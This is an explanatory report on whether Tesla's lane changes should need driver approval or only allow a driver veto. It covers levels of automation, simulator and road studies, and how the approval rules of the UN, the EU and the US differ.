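Consumer Reports did not evaluate automatic lane changes in these tests. Autopilot's capability score of 9 out of 10 was for keeping its lane and controlling its speed, so it doesn't contradict the 2019 review. According to Teslarati, Tesla received the same capability score in 2020, when it ranked second, so its lower rank in 2023 doesn't mean that it steered worse. Fisher said Tesla had added features without changing the basic system much, while other carmakers improved theirs.

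The low score for keeping the driver engaged is more relevant to unconfirmed lane changes. In the tests, a driver could go about 30 seconds, or more than half a mile at highway speed, without touching the wheel before the Tesla gave an audible alert. BlueCruise and Super Cruise used infrared cameras to check whether drivers were looking at the road. Consumer Reports also criticised Autopilot, as NHTSA later did, for switching off its steering when a driver turned the wheel. Tesla has since made more use of its cabin camera, so the 2023 score may be out of date.

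Most recent road tests have looked at Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Blew Me Away. I Still Wouldn't Buy It*, Hogan (2025) let it drive about 145 of 150 miles and intervened only to park or for fun. *Is Our Tesla Model Y's Full Self-Driving Tech Really Worth $8,000?* reported that Edmunds staff had mixed opinions of it after more than 4,000 miles.

In August 2026, the evaluation company AMCI Testing reported on a 1,000-mile test of the same product. It found that the car handled dramatically better but often made mistakes in choosing routes and lanes (Cannon, 2026, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*). AMCI also warned that smooth driving in good conditions led people to become less alert and miss the sudden errors that still occurred.

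## What changes when a driver vetoes a manoeuvre instead of approving it?

If the driver doesn't respond to a proposed lane change, a Tesla stays in its lane when confirmation is on and changes lanes when it is off. The 2019 option to turn confirmation off therefore reversed the result of doing nothing, which is how an inattentive driver usually responds. Human-factors researchers call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception".

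### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for such arrangements comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and described ten ways of dividing the work between a person and a computer. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 article on air traffic control, give a later version of the list, which runs roughly as follows:

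1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
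10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Lane changes with confirmation are at level 5, and those without it are at level 6. Auto Lane Change is harder to place because the driver alone decides to change lanes, as at level 1, but the car then steers.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with such cases by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. Auto Lane Change automates the action and leaves the decision to the driver, while Navigate on Autopilot automates part of the decision too. The confirmation setting mainly affects the decision stage:

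| Function | Level of the decision | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Lane Change | 1 | The car stays in its lane |
| Navigate on Autopilot, confirmation on | 5 | The car stays in its lane |
| Navigate on Autopilot, confirmation off | 6 | The car changes lanes when its checks are clear |
| Exits and interchanges, in either mode | 6 | The car takes the ramp |

Level 6 requires that the person learn of the action in time to stop it. If the chime and the vibration are off and the driver is looking elsewhere, they may not notice the lane change until the car is moving sideways, in which case the feature works at level 7 for them.

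Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. Without the confirmation step, the driver goes from approving or rejecting each proposed lane change to watching for a bad one that could begin at any time.

### When the driver isn't paying attention

Suppose the software misjudges a gap while the driver is reading a text message. If the lane change needs the driver's approval, the driver doesn't touch the turn signal, and the car stays behind a truck or misses an exit. If the car changes lanes unless the driver cancels, it pulls out and somebody else has to brake.

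A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the share of the time that the driver is paying attention, *r* the chance that an inattentive driver approves a suggestion anyway, and *l* the chance that an attentive driver cancels too late. Assume also that attentive drivers always recognise a dangerous lane change. The share of dangerous lane changes that go ahead is then:

- under approval, (1 − *a*) × *r*;
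- under a veto, (1 − *a*) + *a* × *l*.

If drivers pay attention 90 percent of the time, half of the inattentive ones approve by reflex, and one attentive driver in ten vetoes too late, then 5 percent of dangerous lane changes go ahead under approval and 19 percent under a veto. If every inattentive driver approves by reflex, the approval figure rises to 10 percent, still below the 19 percent under a veto.

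These numbers are invented, but in this model reflex approval alone doesn't make the veto safer. A defender of the veto would also have to show that asking for approval makes drivers less attentive. With the first set of numbers, attention under approval would have to fall from 90 to 62 percent before the two systems were equally safe, or to 81 percent if all inattentive drivers approved by reflex.

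Cockpit automation brought a similar change for pilots. According to Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, it has reduced errors in which a pilot does the wrong thing and increased errors in which a pilot fails to act when necessary. A driver who makes the second kind of error will fail to veto an unsafe lane change.

A missed lane change can be dangerous, because a driver who realises late that the car is still in the wrong lane for an exit may cut across traffic to reach it. But that driver chooses to take the risk, whereas under a veto the car can make a risky manoeuvre without the driver choosing anything.

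### How long a veto takes

To stop a bad lane change, the driver has to notice the signal, look at the target lane, judge the gap and act before the car enters the lane. The time available is the length of the warning plus the time the car takes to reach the lane line once it starts moving sideways.

The length of Tesla's warning is unknown, but measurements of other cars allow an estimate of the second part. Mattas and colleagues found that the quickest system took around 5 seconds to change lanes, while others took 7 or more. The sideways speed rose and fell in a smooth, roughly sinusoidal curve. A 6-foot-wide car in the middle of a 12-foot lane has 3 feet between its side and the line. On that curve, its side would reach the line about 1.8 seconds into a 5-second lane change, or 2.6 seconds into a 7-second one.

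The UN regulation that Mattas and colleagues used as a benchmark includes an assumed driver reaction time of 1.4 seconds when a car moves in ahead. In the time budget, this can stand for the time a driver takes to notice the turn signal and move a hand to the lever. But the signal only shows that a lane change is coming, so the driver must still check whether it is safe. The table adds an assumed 1.5 seconds for checking the mirror and the blind spot.

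| Step | Driver watching the road | Driver who has just looked down at the touchscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Finish looking at the screen | 0 s | 2.0 s |
| Notice the signal and move a hand | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Check the lane and judge the gap | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 2.9 s | 4.9 s |

If the car signals one second before it moves, the driver has between 2.8 and 3.6 seconds until it reaches the lane line. A driver who is watching the road can just about veto the lane change in that time, though the car will already be moving sideways. A driver who is looking at the touchscreen can't, and needs around three seconds of warning.

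*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) found that glances at the central touchscreen were on average 0.45 seconds longer when partial automation was steering than in manual driving, and that the probability of a glance longer than two seconds was 263 percent higher. It cites an earlier study by Morando and colleagues that put that increase at 425 percent.

Unhurried drivers take longer still. Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018), in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, found that after a slow vehicle moved into the lane ahead, drivers took between 5.9 and 7.1 seconds on average to switch on the indicator to pass it. They also cite an experiment without a time limit in which drivers took from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds to resume control from an automated car. Drivers would presumably react faster to a car cutting across traffic, so these times aren't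 estimates for a veto. But a fixed warning period has to be long enough for slow drivers, whereas a car that needs approval can wait for them, at least until it reaches the exit.

### Vetoing too early or too late

Even a driver who reacts quickly has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this problem with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. They asked the group to imagine a future system in which aircraft mostly chose their own routes and controllers intervened only in exceptional cases. In the scenario, one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude as rush-hour traffic approached.

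Taking control of all the incoming aircraft immediately would have overloaded the controllers and might have been unnecessary. Waiting until they knew which aircraft were in danger would have left them little time to help. They considered several compromises, agreed on none, and finally suggested that the incoming pilots could see the problem better than controllers could. Dekker and Woods called this a double bind that training and experience could not remove. The exercise involved a small group working without time pressure, so it shows how the dilemma arises but not how often controllers would fail.

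A driver supervising lane changes faces a quicker version of this dilemma, which fits Fisher's complaint that monitoring is harder than changing lanes.

Dekker and Woods also distinguish between a problem and an exception, which they define as a problem that others aren't handling well. A driver can see a fast car approaching in the mirror, but can't see whether the Tesla has detected it. Dekker and Woods recommend that automation show when it is having difficulty, instead of working silently until it reaches its limit. A Tesla could do this by marking the approaching vehicle it is waiting for. A driver who sees a vehicle that the display doesn't show then knows to cancel the lane change.

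Drivers also learn very little from early vetoes, because once they cancel, they never find out whether the car would have waited for the gap. Dekker and Woods expected supervisors to intervene early after a close call, then gradually later until the next one.

### Experiments on approving and vetoing lane changes

*Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* (Muslim, Itoh and colleagues, 2021) came closest to comparing approval and veto directly. Forty people aged 22 to 69 each drove with four automated systems in a simulator. In every drive, the car came up behind a traffic jam moving at 20 km/h (12 mph) while a few cars passed in the next lane at 60 km/h. The first system only slowed down, and the second advised the driver to take over and change lanes. The third changed lanes if the driver pressed a button to approve. The fourth announced that it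 would change lanes in six seconds unless the driver pressed a button to stop it.

| Driver's first response | Approval | Six-second veto |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the button | 36 (to approve) | 9 (to cancel) |
| Put hands on the steering wheel | 2 | 6 |
| Did nothing | 2 | 25 |

According to the article's text, about 40 percent of drivers pressed the button to cancel, but this matches the article's table only if the six drivers who reached for the steering wheel are included.

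Since 36 drivers approved the lane change in one drive and 15 responded with the button or the wheel in the other, at least 11 must have done both. Those drivers probably didn't object to changing lanes but didn't want the car to start before they were ready. Drivers trusted the veto system least of the four. When asked why, they said it gave them only six seconds to decide while faster cars were passing. They also took longer to react with it than with the approval system.

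The 25 who did nothing are harder to interpret. Some probably checked the lane and agreed, and others may not have checked at all, but under a veto both groups look the same in the data.

Unlike Navigate on Autopilot, the simulated system worked only at low speeds and was Level 3, so drivers didn't have to watch the road. None of its lane changes was dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show how many dangerous ones drivers would have stopped.

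Madigan and colleagues tested something closer to Auto Lane Change. In a motorway simulator, 29 people passed 12 slow vehicles in each of three drives. They drove by hand in one, took over from a car that was steering itself in another, and moved the indicator lever to make the car overtake in the third. They took 5.9 seconds to signal with the lever and 6.0 when driving by hand, but 7.1 when they had to take over. After taking over, they also kept their lane and speed less steadily than when driving by hand. Most preferred the lever. Asking a driver to start a lane change therefore doesn't seem to slow them down, though the overtaking lane was always empty, so nobody had to judge a gap.

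Banks and Stanton reached a compatible conclusion by mapping the tasks and communication between driver and car. Their analysis suggested that letting the driver initiate commands keeps them involved in controlling the car. However, the analysis only models who does what, so it doesn't show whether drivers look in their mirrors.

### How Tesla drivers respond to warnings

A veto relies on drivers noticing the car's messages. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed twelve people driving a Model S on English public roads for about 40 minutes each. The car used a version of Autopilot older than Navigate on Autopilot. Eleven drivers kept their hands off the wheel long enough to trigger the visual message to hold it. The message appeared 20 times, and in seven cases the driver hadn't responded 15 seconds later, when the car sounded a chime.

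One driver, who appeared relaxed and was looking outside the car, missed the message for the full 15 seconds. The driver seemed confused by the chime and took hold of the wheel only after the safety driver in the passenger seat said to. A Tesla can complete a lane change in less than 15 seconds. This is a good reason not to turn off both the chime and the vibration, which leaves only the visual prompt.

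Four of the twelve drivers were also mistaken at some point about whether Autopilot was on. One kept both hands hovering near the wheel while signalling to leave the road, to see whether the car would do it. A slight touch switched Autopilot off, but the driver didn't notice and kept both hands off the wheel even though the car was no longer steering itself. Someone who stops a lane change by holding the wheel could also fail to notice that Autopilot is off.

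The participants had used simpler driver assistance but received only a short introduction to Autopilot. The researchers also prompted them to switch it on and off during the drive. Experienced owners may do better, but Banks and colleagues doubted that experience would solve the problem entirely, partly because Tesla keeps changing the software.

Recordings of ordinary owners would be more informative. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has collected them in a long-running study of how people use modern cars. *Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild* (2020) uses a set of clips from this study, in which drivers switched off Tesla's Autopilot in non-critical situations, to develop software that recognises where a driver is looking. The study's 29 vehicles recorded the driver's face, the cabin, the road ahead and data from the car. Such recordings could show whether drivers check the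 mirror before approving a lane change, and whether they still check it when the car changes lanes without approval.

Drivers may also misunderstand their role. The European Transport Safety Council's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* argues that an ordinary person would see very little difference between a Level 2 system that changes lanes by itself and a Level 3 system, even though the driver remains responsible only in the Level 2 system. This is plausible, especially for a driver who has watched the car make hundreds of good lane changes, but it is an argument rather than a measured result.

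### The case for the veto

Defenders of the 2019 option can fairly reply that people often approve things without checking them. The best evidence comes from airline pilots, who are far better trained than drivers. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when short of time.

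Pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson gives an example from another part of the cockpit: when a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, and pilots often don't notice because they have no reason to look. Similarly, a driver who approves a lane change agrees to move into the next lane, but may not expect the car to brake as soon as it gets there, as Consumer Reports' test car did.

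*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation made pilots worse at detecting conflicts, so greater trust alone doesn't explain their mistakes.

Requiring the driver to use the indicator and hold the wheel doesn't guarantee that they are watching for other traffic either, as Fuchs points out about automated lane changes. On Interstate 24, Mattas and colleagues recorded one assisted lane change that forced the driver behind to brake hard, and the people in the cars judged it unsafe. The car that made it changed lanes only when its driver requested it, so requiring a request didn't prevent the manoeuvre. However, the researchers had deliberately placed another of their cars nearby to test the system's limits, and an ordinary driver might not have requested that lane change.

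Repeated requests also add to the driver's work. A driver who gets a prompt every seven miles or so has to look at the display, decide and respond, often in traffic that already needs their attention. *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, 78.2 percent of whom said automation had surprised them at some point. The pilots strongly preferred approval, mainly because it kept them in control, but they leaned more towards the veto when time was short, workload was high or the task wasn't critical. Passing a slow truck on an empty highway could reasonably count as non-critical. Heavy traffic makes the pass more critical but also raises the workload, so the survey doesn't clearly favour either arrangement there. It also measured the pilots' preferences, not their performance.

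The most ambitious argument is that a driver who doesn't have to answer prompts can watch the traffic better. *Shift the gaze*, by Illgner, Miličić and Baumann, cites research in which drivers monitored less when they confirmed lane changes on a touchscreen than when they used a natural action such as steering. Using the turn signal in a Tesla is closer to the natural action, although the prompt appears on a screen.

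Illgner and colleagues put 124 BMW employees in a simulator on a route with roundabouts, junctions and traffic lights. With one system, drivers had to confirm each manoeuvre with the accelerator or a button. The other system went ahead if the way seemed clear and the driver had looked in the required directions. Around the start of a manoeuvre, drivers using the second system looked along the car's intended path 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent for those who had to confirm. The two groups reported similar mental workload. In two situations, the second system tried to pull out in front of a vehicle with the right of way, and every driver stopped it.

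That result is encouraging but only weakly supports Tesla's 2019 version. Looking along the intended path isn't necessarily better, because a driver who looks elsewhere may be checking for cross traffic. More importantly, the system tested accepted a glance in place of a button press and stopped at the junction if it got neither, so inattention still prevented the manoeuvre. Navigate on Autopilot, by contrast, checked only for hands on the wheel.

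With the second system, drivers who could brake without switching the automation off braked in 24.6 percent of potentially hazardous situations, compared with 12.9 percent for drivers whose braking switched it off. The difference wasn't significant among drivers who had to confirm manoeuvres. In a Tesla, pressing the brake ends Autosteer and the cruise control, which may discourage the early, cautious intervention that vetoing a manoeuvre requires.

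Other research also suggests that drivers can remain attentive if the car checks where they are looking. A report published by VDA, the German car industry's association, found that drivers using hands-free systems watched the road as well as or better than those who had to hold the wheel, and took no longer to intervene, provided that cameras monitored their glances. In *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025), 27 people drove 354,768 miles with a partial automation system over 14 months and were highly responsive when it reminded them to pay attention. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road study whose cars included a 2018 Tesla Model 3, found that drivers' alertness and mental workload did not differ between manual driving and partial automation, so using partial automation need not make a driver drowsy.

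None of these three compared approval with a veto. They show that good monitoring could make a veto safer, but it would also make approval safer by catching drivers who confirm without looking.

### Which arrangement do the data favour?

The data support approval over a veto when a car can't detect whether its driver has checked the next lane. Drivers in the closest experiment reacted faster and were more trusting when the car asked for approval first, and research on glances and missed warnings suggests that many drivers would be late with a veto. The pilots' mistakes show that approval is an imperfect safeguard, but not that a veto is better, because someone who misses a problem when asked about it will probably also miss it without being asked.

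IIHS, a safety research institute funded by US insurers, also holds in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* that partially automated cars shouldn't change lanes or overtake without input from the driver. Its president, David Harkey, argues that drivers find it harder to stay focused as automation becomes more reliable.

We don't know how large the difference is on real roads. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a UK government review of 59 studies, warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on existing Level 2 research when considering manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. The Interstate 24 experiment included one car that asked for confirmation and another that changed lanes without it. However, there weren't enough data to compare how much room the two cars left for following traffic, because both were being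 used for other tests when the researchers took those measurements.

A useful experiment would give two groups of drivers the same car, one group with each setting, for long enough to form habits. Researchers would then stage bad lane changes in a simulator or on a closed track, and record where the drivers looked and how many of the lane changes went ahead. If 10 percent went ahead under approval and 20 percent under a veto, the study would need about 200 drivers in each group, with one staged lane change per driver, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is ten times as many people as Muslim and colleagues tested, but a carmaker could easily afford it.

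## Why did Europe keep the confirmation when the United States did not?

In Europe, an authority has to approve a new driver-assistance function before a carmaker can sell it, and in 2019 the steering rules had no provisions for a car that decides by itself when to change lanes. In the United States, Tesla didn't need anyone's approval. Navigate on Autosteer still requires European drivers to confirm each lane change, but by late November 2026 twelve EU countries had approved a newer Tesla system that can change lanes without confirmation.

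### Self-certification and "regulatory approval"

When RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved that newer system, it explained how the EU and US rules differ. In the EU, a national authority examines a vehicle or component in advance and issues a type approval, which covers every car of that design. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the regulator checks them once they are in use. Electrek notes that Tesla can therefore send software updates to US cars without prior approval.

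No federal safety standard covered automated lane changes in April 2019, so Tesla could let drivers turn off confirmation as soon as the company was satisfied with the option. NHTSA could step in later if it found a safety defect.

Tesla nevertheless often told Americans that new features depended on regulators. It sold Enhanced Autopilot in 2016 "subject to regulatory approval", and in January 2019 Musk promised the new option wherever regulators approved it. In Europe, regulators do have to approve such features. In the United States, the phrase could have meant that NHTSA hadn't objected, or that state law allowed the feature. California, for example, requires permits for self-driving cars, but not for Level 2 cars with a supervising driver. Or Musk may have been thinking only of other countries. An American customer could easily have taken the phrase to mean that a government agency had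 tested the feature, which no agency had to do.

### Three kinds of lane change in Regulation 79

Most of the EU's technical rules for vehicle systems come from a United Nations forum in Geneva. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, says the forum's rules on assisted driving also apply in Japan and Russia, but not in the United States or Canada.

Automated steering came under Regulation 79. A new version took effect on 18 October 2018, eight days before Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot to US customers. In United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), three categories of automated steering cover lane changes, and they match Tesla's three designs closely:

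| Category | Definition | Tesla's design | Could an authority approve it under Regulation 79 in 2018? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | The car makes a single manoeuvre when the driver commands it | Auto Lane Change | Yes |
| D | The car indicates that a manoeuvre is possible, and makes it only after the driver confirms | Navigate on Autopilot, confirmation on | No |
| E | The car keeps looking for possible manoeuvres and completes them without further command or confirmation | Navigate on Autopilot, confirmation off | No |

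European regulators had written requirements for the simplest kind of lane change and excluded the other two, Categories D and E, "until specific provisions are introduced". The regulation therefore doesn't show that they had compared driver approval with a driver veto and preferred approval.

This makes it puzzling that Tesla could sell even the version with confirmation in Europe. The likely explanation is that a driver who uses the turn signal after seeing a suggestion gives the same command that Category C requires, and an authority could treat the suggestion as just information. This is an inference, and it doesn't fit perfectly, because according to Tesla's manual, drivers can also confirm by pulling the stalk. But with confirmation off, the driver gives no command, so Tesla couldn't have presented that version as Category C.

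Tesla could have asked for an exemption for new technology, but this would have required a national authority to examine the feature first.

### Time limits and rear sensors

For Category C, Regulation 79 sets a timetable that starts when the driver switches on the turn signal:

| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The car may start moving sideways, but no earlier |
| 3 seconds | The front wheel may reach the lane line, but no earlier. If the driver isn't holding the wheel, the car must show a warning by now |
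| 5 seconds | The front wheel must have reached the line, or the car cancels the lane change |
| Less than 5 seconds after reaching the line | The rear wheels must be fully across |

The car must also cancel the lane change if the driver isn't holding the wheel when the car is about to cross the lane line. The driver can cancel at any time by switching off the turn signal.

The five-second limit keeps the delay between the driver's check and the lane change short. A driver who looks over their shoulder and then signals knows that the car will either reach the lane line within five seconds or cancel the lane change. Without that limit, a car could wait for a gap and move when the driver was no longer looking.

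The three-second minimum would also help a driver veto a lane change. By the earlier estimate, three seconds would be just enough for a driver watching the road, but too short for one who has just looked down at the touchscreen. The limits have changed since 2018. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* lists a 2020 amendment that added a "two-step" way for drivers to command these lane changes.

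The regulation also requires the car's sensors to detect a motorcycle approaching from behind in the next lane from at least 55 metres (180 feet) away. Each time the driver starts the car, the sensors must detect a moving object beyond their declared range before the car can change lanes, which helps to show that they are working.

A lane change must not go ahead if a vehicle behind is closer than a critical distance:

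*S* = 0.4(*v*ᵣ − *v*) + (*v*ᵣ − *v*)²/6 + *v*

Here *v* is the speed of the car changing lanes and *v*ᵣ the speed of the vehicle behind, both in metres per second. The first term is how much the gap shrinks before the other driver starts to brake, which is taken to be 0.4 seconds after the car reaches the line. The second is how much it shrinks while that driver brakes at 3 m/s², and the third is the one-second gap left between them. The turn signal has been flashing for at least three seconds by the time the other driver brakes, so that driver has had longer to react than the 0.4 seconds suggests.

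If the Tesla is doing 100 km/h (62 mph) and the other car 130 km/h (81 mph), the three terms come to 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 metres, so the critical distance is about 43 metres (140 feet). At lower speeds the Tesla's sensors need to reach further, because the other car is gaining on it faster. A car with the minimum sensor range of 55 metres normally can't use the function below about 85 km/h (53 mph).

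These requirements address the most serious fault Consumer Reports found in 2019, when its Model 3 seemed to detect fast cars too late. Regulators had designed a track test for this problem a year before Tesla and Consumer Reports disagreed about it in public, though the requirements don't show that European Teslas were better at detecting fast cars in time.

### What Tesla's manuals show

As of October 2026, Tesla tells drivers in its Irish Model S manual to confirm each lane change with the turn signal or the stalk. The customisation menu has only two settings, one for starting the feature on every trip and one for speed-based lane changes.

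The Tesla manual for US cars lists two settings that the Irish manual does not, Require Lane Change Confirmation and one that turns off prompts to leave the passing lane. The Irish manual also has no warning about sudden lane changes, since drivers in Ireland cannot turn confirmation off.

An older European edition, Tesla's *Navigate on Autopilot*, was in use in January 2025 and has the same two settings. Tesla notes in all these manuals that features vary by region and software version, so the manuals can't prove that no European car ever had the option to change lanes without confirmation. But Tesla documents that option carefully for American owners and would have little reason to hide it from European ones.

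Mad Max is available in both places, but for an Irish driver it can only mean more suggestions.

The Irish manual describes European cars taking exits and interchanges as US cars do, and it doesn't mention confirmation. This behavior looks more like Category E than Category C, although an authority might see it as lane keeping where the exit lane splits from the highway.

### Regulation 171

The UN replaced these piecemeal rules with a regulation written for Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect on 22 September 2024 and was meant to fill the gap left by Regulation 79. It distinguishes driver-initiated, driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres, which correspond to Categories C, D and E.

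Confirmed manoeuvres finally got their own requirements. The car has to show a specific visual signal, give the driver enough time to respond, and do nothing if the driver doesn't confirm. It may suggest a lane change only for a justifiable reason, and not if it detects that other drivers would have to brake or swerve unreasonably. After the driver confirms, the car must check again that the lane is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. Several of these rules would have addressed the poor suggestions that Consumer Reports saw in 2018.

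The original text contains only the word "Reserved" under the heading for system-initiated manoeuvres. Elsewhere it requires that the driver get "sufficient notice to react" to such a manoeuvre, but doesn't specify how many seconds. More than five years after Tesla released unconfirmed lane changes in the United States, the UN still had no detailed rules for them.

The regulation emphasizes driver monitoring more than Regulation 79 did. The car has to check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both, and warn a driver who seems disengaged. It may not start a manoeuvre during that warning, and it must come to a safe stop if the driver never responds. UNECE concedes that cameras can't tell whether a driver looking ahead is thinking about the road. It also expects that drivers will supervise less as a system gets better. ETSC called the monitoring rules an improvement but objected that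 drivers could still be distracted for up to five seconds, which it described as 2.5 times the safe limit.

UN members then began to allow what they had reserved:

- The first set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted, was designed to permit system-initiated manoeuvres, driving without hands on the wheel, or both.
- A separate change removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres, apparently from the original version only, so that nobody would misread it as allowing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, countries adopted it by 41 votes to none.
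- A second set would let cars start their own manoeuvres hands-off on motorways, and on other roads if the driver holds the wheel, as ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) describes it. A UN working party adopted the draft and sent it on for a final vote.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the second set's better driver monitoring, but thought that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

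### What European authorities have approved for Tesla

Tesla didn't wait for the second set. Under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, a carmaker can seek an exemption for technology that the rules don't yet cover. The carmaker applies to the authority of one member state, according to European Commission guidance. If the authority agrees, it can issue a provisional approval for its own country. Other countries may recognise the approval, and a committee of all member states can vote to extend it to the whole EU.

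RDW, the Dutch regulator, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) describes this as an approval under Regulation 171. But ETSC's letter to RDW, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), argued that the system seemed to go beyond even the second set of amendments. The system combines hands-off driving with manoeuvres it starts itself, including in towns.

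RDW points out that, before Tesla, BMW had approval for hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes, and Ford had used Article 39 for BlueCruise.

RDW allows Tesla drivers to take their hands off the wheel if they are ready to take over immediately. Sensors monitor their eyes and check whether their hands are available, and the car temporarily locks out drivers who keep ignoring its warnings. Tesla has to report on the system every month instead of once a year.

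RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) of driving with the system in Europe. That is only about twice the distance Tesla had tested without confirmation before its 2019 US release, but this time an outside body also ran its own tests and checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data.

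By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". RDW didn't define the term, but if it means crashes with injuries, this is a good result. The distance is nearly four times what Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to show an injury rate no worse than that of US drivers, although US drivers are a poor benchmark for Dutch roads. In its first explanation, RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June it softened this to "at least as safe".

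According to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, twelve EU countries had approved the system by 25 November 2026: the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 countries that together have 65 percent of the EU's population. Tesla is three votes short, as Prior's headline says, but it is also well short on population, because these twelve countries have only about 29 percent. Adding Germany would bring that to a little under half, so Tesla also needs several other large countries.

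Germany's transport minister supports a quick EU-wide approval, although Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval as of October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Sweden and France had concerns, and speeding was one of the main obstacles. Under Regulation 171, a driver can't set a standing margin above the speed limit, but Tesla's system could exceed the limit by up to 50 percent. Tesla asked to cut that to 10 percent in Europe, and RDW agreed in November. Both figures are from Afonso (2026), *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany's transport ministry objected that the old one was misleading.

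The vote will now take place on 15 December at the earliest, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission still wants safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

In this public argument, governments have disagreed mostly about speed and the product's name, and little about lane changes. ETSC has criticized the lack of driver confirmation, which kept Tesla's 2019 option out of Europe, more than the governments have.

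### Safety ratings that ask for confirmation

Some organisations in Europe and the United States that rate car safety still favour confirmation. The assisted-driving protocol of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, defines lane change assistance as a function that the driver initiates, or that the system proposes and the driver confirms. Tesla's unconfirmed lane changes fall outside that definition.

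In the United States, IIHS also asks for driver confirmation of lane changes in its ratings of partial automation safeguards. In the first ratings, published in March 2024, 11 of the 14 systems rated poor, including both Autopilot and the beta version of Full Self-Driving, and none rated good. The overall rating also covers driver monitoring, warnings and what the car does when a driver stops responding, so Tesla's poor ratings don't reflect lane changes alone. IIHS tested 2023 software, and Tesla has since changed its driver monitoring.

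The IIHS ratings may persuade a buyer or embarrass a carmaker, but they have no legal force, so Tesla could keep selling the option in the United States whatever IIHS thought of it.

### The case for each approach

Requiring approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the company. That matters with lane changes because much of the risk falls on people in other cars, who never agreed to test the feature. A regulator can also demand data that Tesla wouldn't publish. In 2019, Americans had to rely on Tesla's statement that the versions with and without confirmation were comparably safe.

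ETSC goes further and wants regulators to prohibit system-initiated lane changes in Level 2 cars until scientists agree that they are safe. It argues that carmakers justify weaker performance by saying that the driver is supervising, even though people supervise automation badly. It also thinks it unfair to blame drivers for a manoeuvre they didn't choose. If a car is good enough to change lanes by itself, ETSC would rather it had a Level 3 system.

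But waiting for scientific agreement could take a very long time, and it is difficult to study a feature that nobody is allowed to use. Self-certification lets companies improve their products quickly and produces evidence from real roads. European rules also held back designs for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2018, for example, Regulation 79 had no provisions for confirmed lane changes either, even though confirmation gave drivers an extra chance to refuse a bad lane change.

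The evidence behind an early approval isn't necessarily public. RDW keeps some of it confidential because it contains Tesla's commercial information. ETSC complains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the EU committee also meets in private and that outsiders have no formal way to raise questions.

Europe's oversight is weaker after a car goes on sale. NHTSA and the NTSB collect data on crashes involving these systems and investigate them, but ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent dedicated authority. The United States therefore learns more from failures that a European regulator might have prevented. The European approach was better suited to the 2019 option, because a sensor test and a few weeks of supervised driving could have revealed faults that Consumer Reports found only after the release. But Europe would need American-style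 crash investigation to find out whether its tests work.

### No comparison of crash rates

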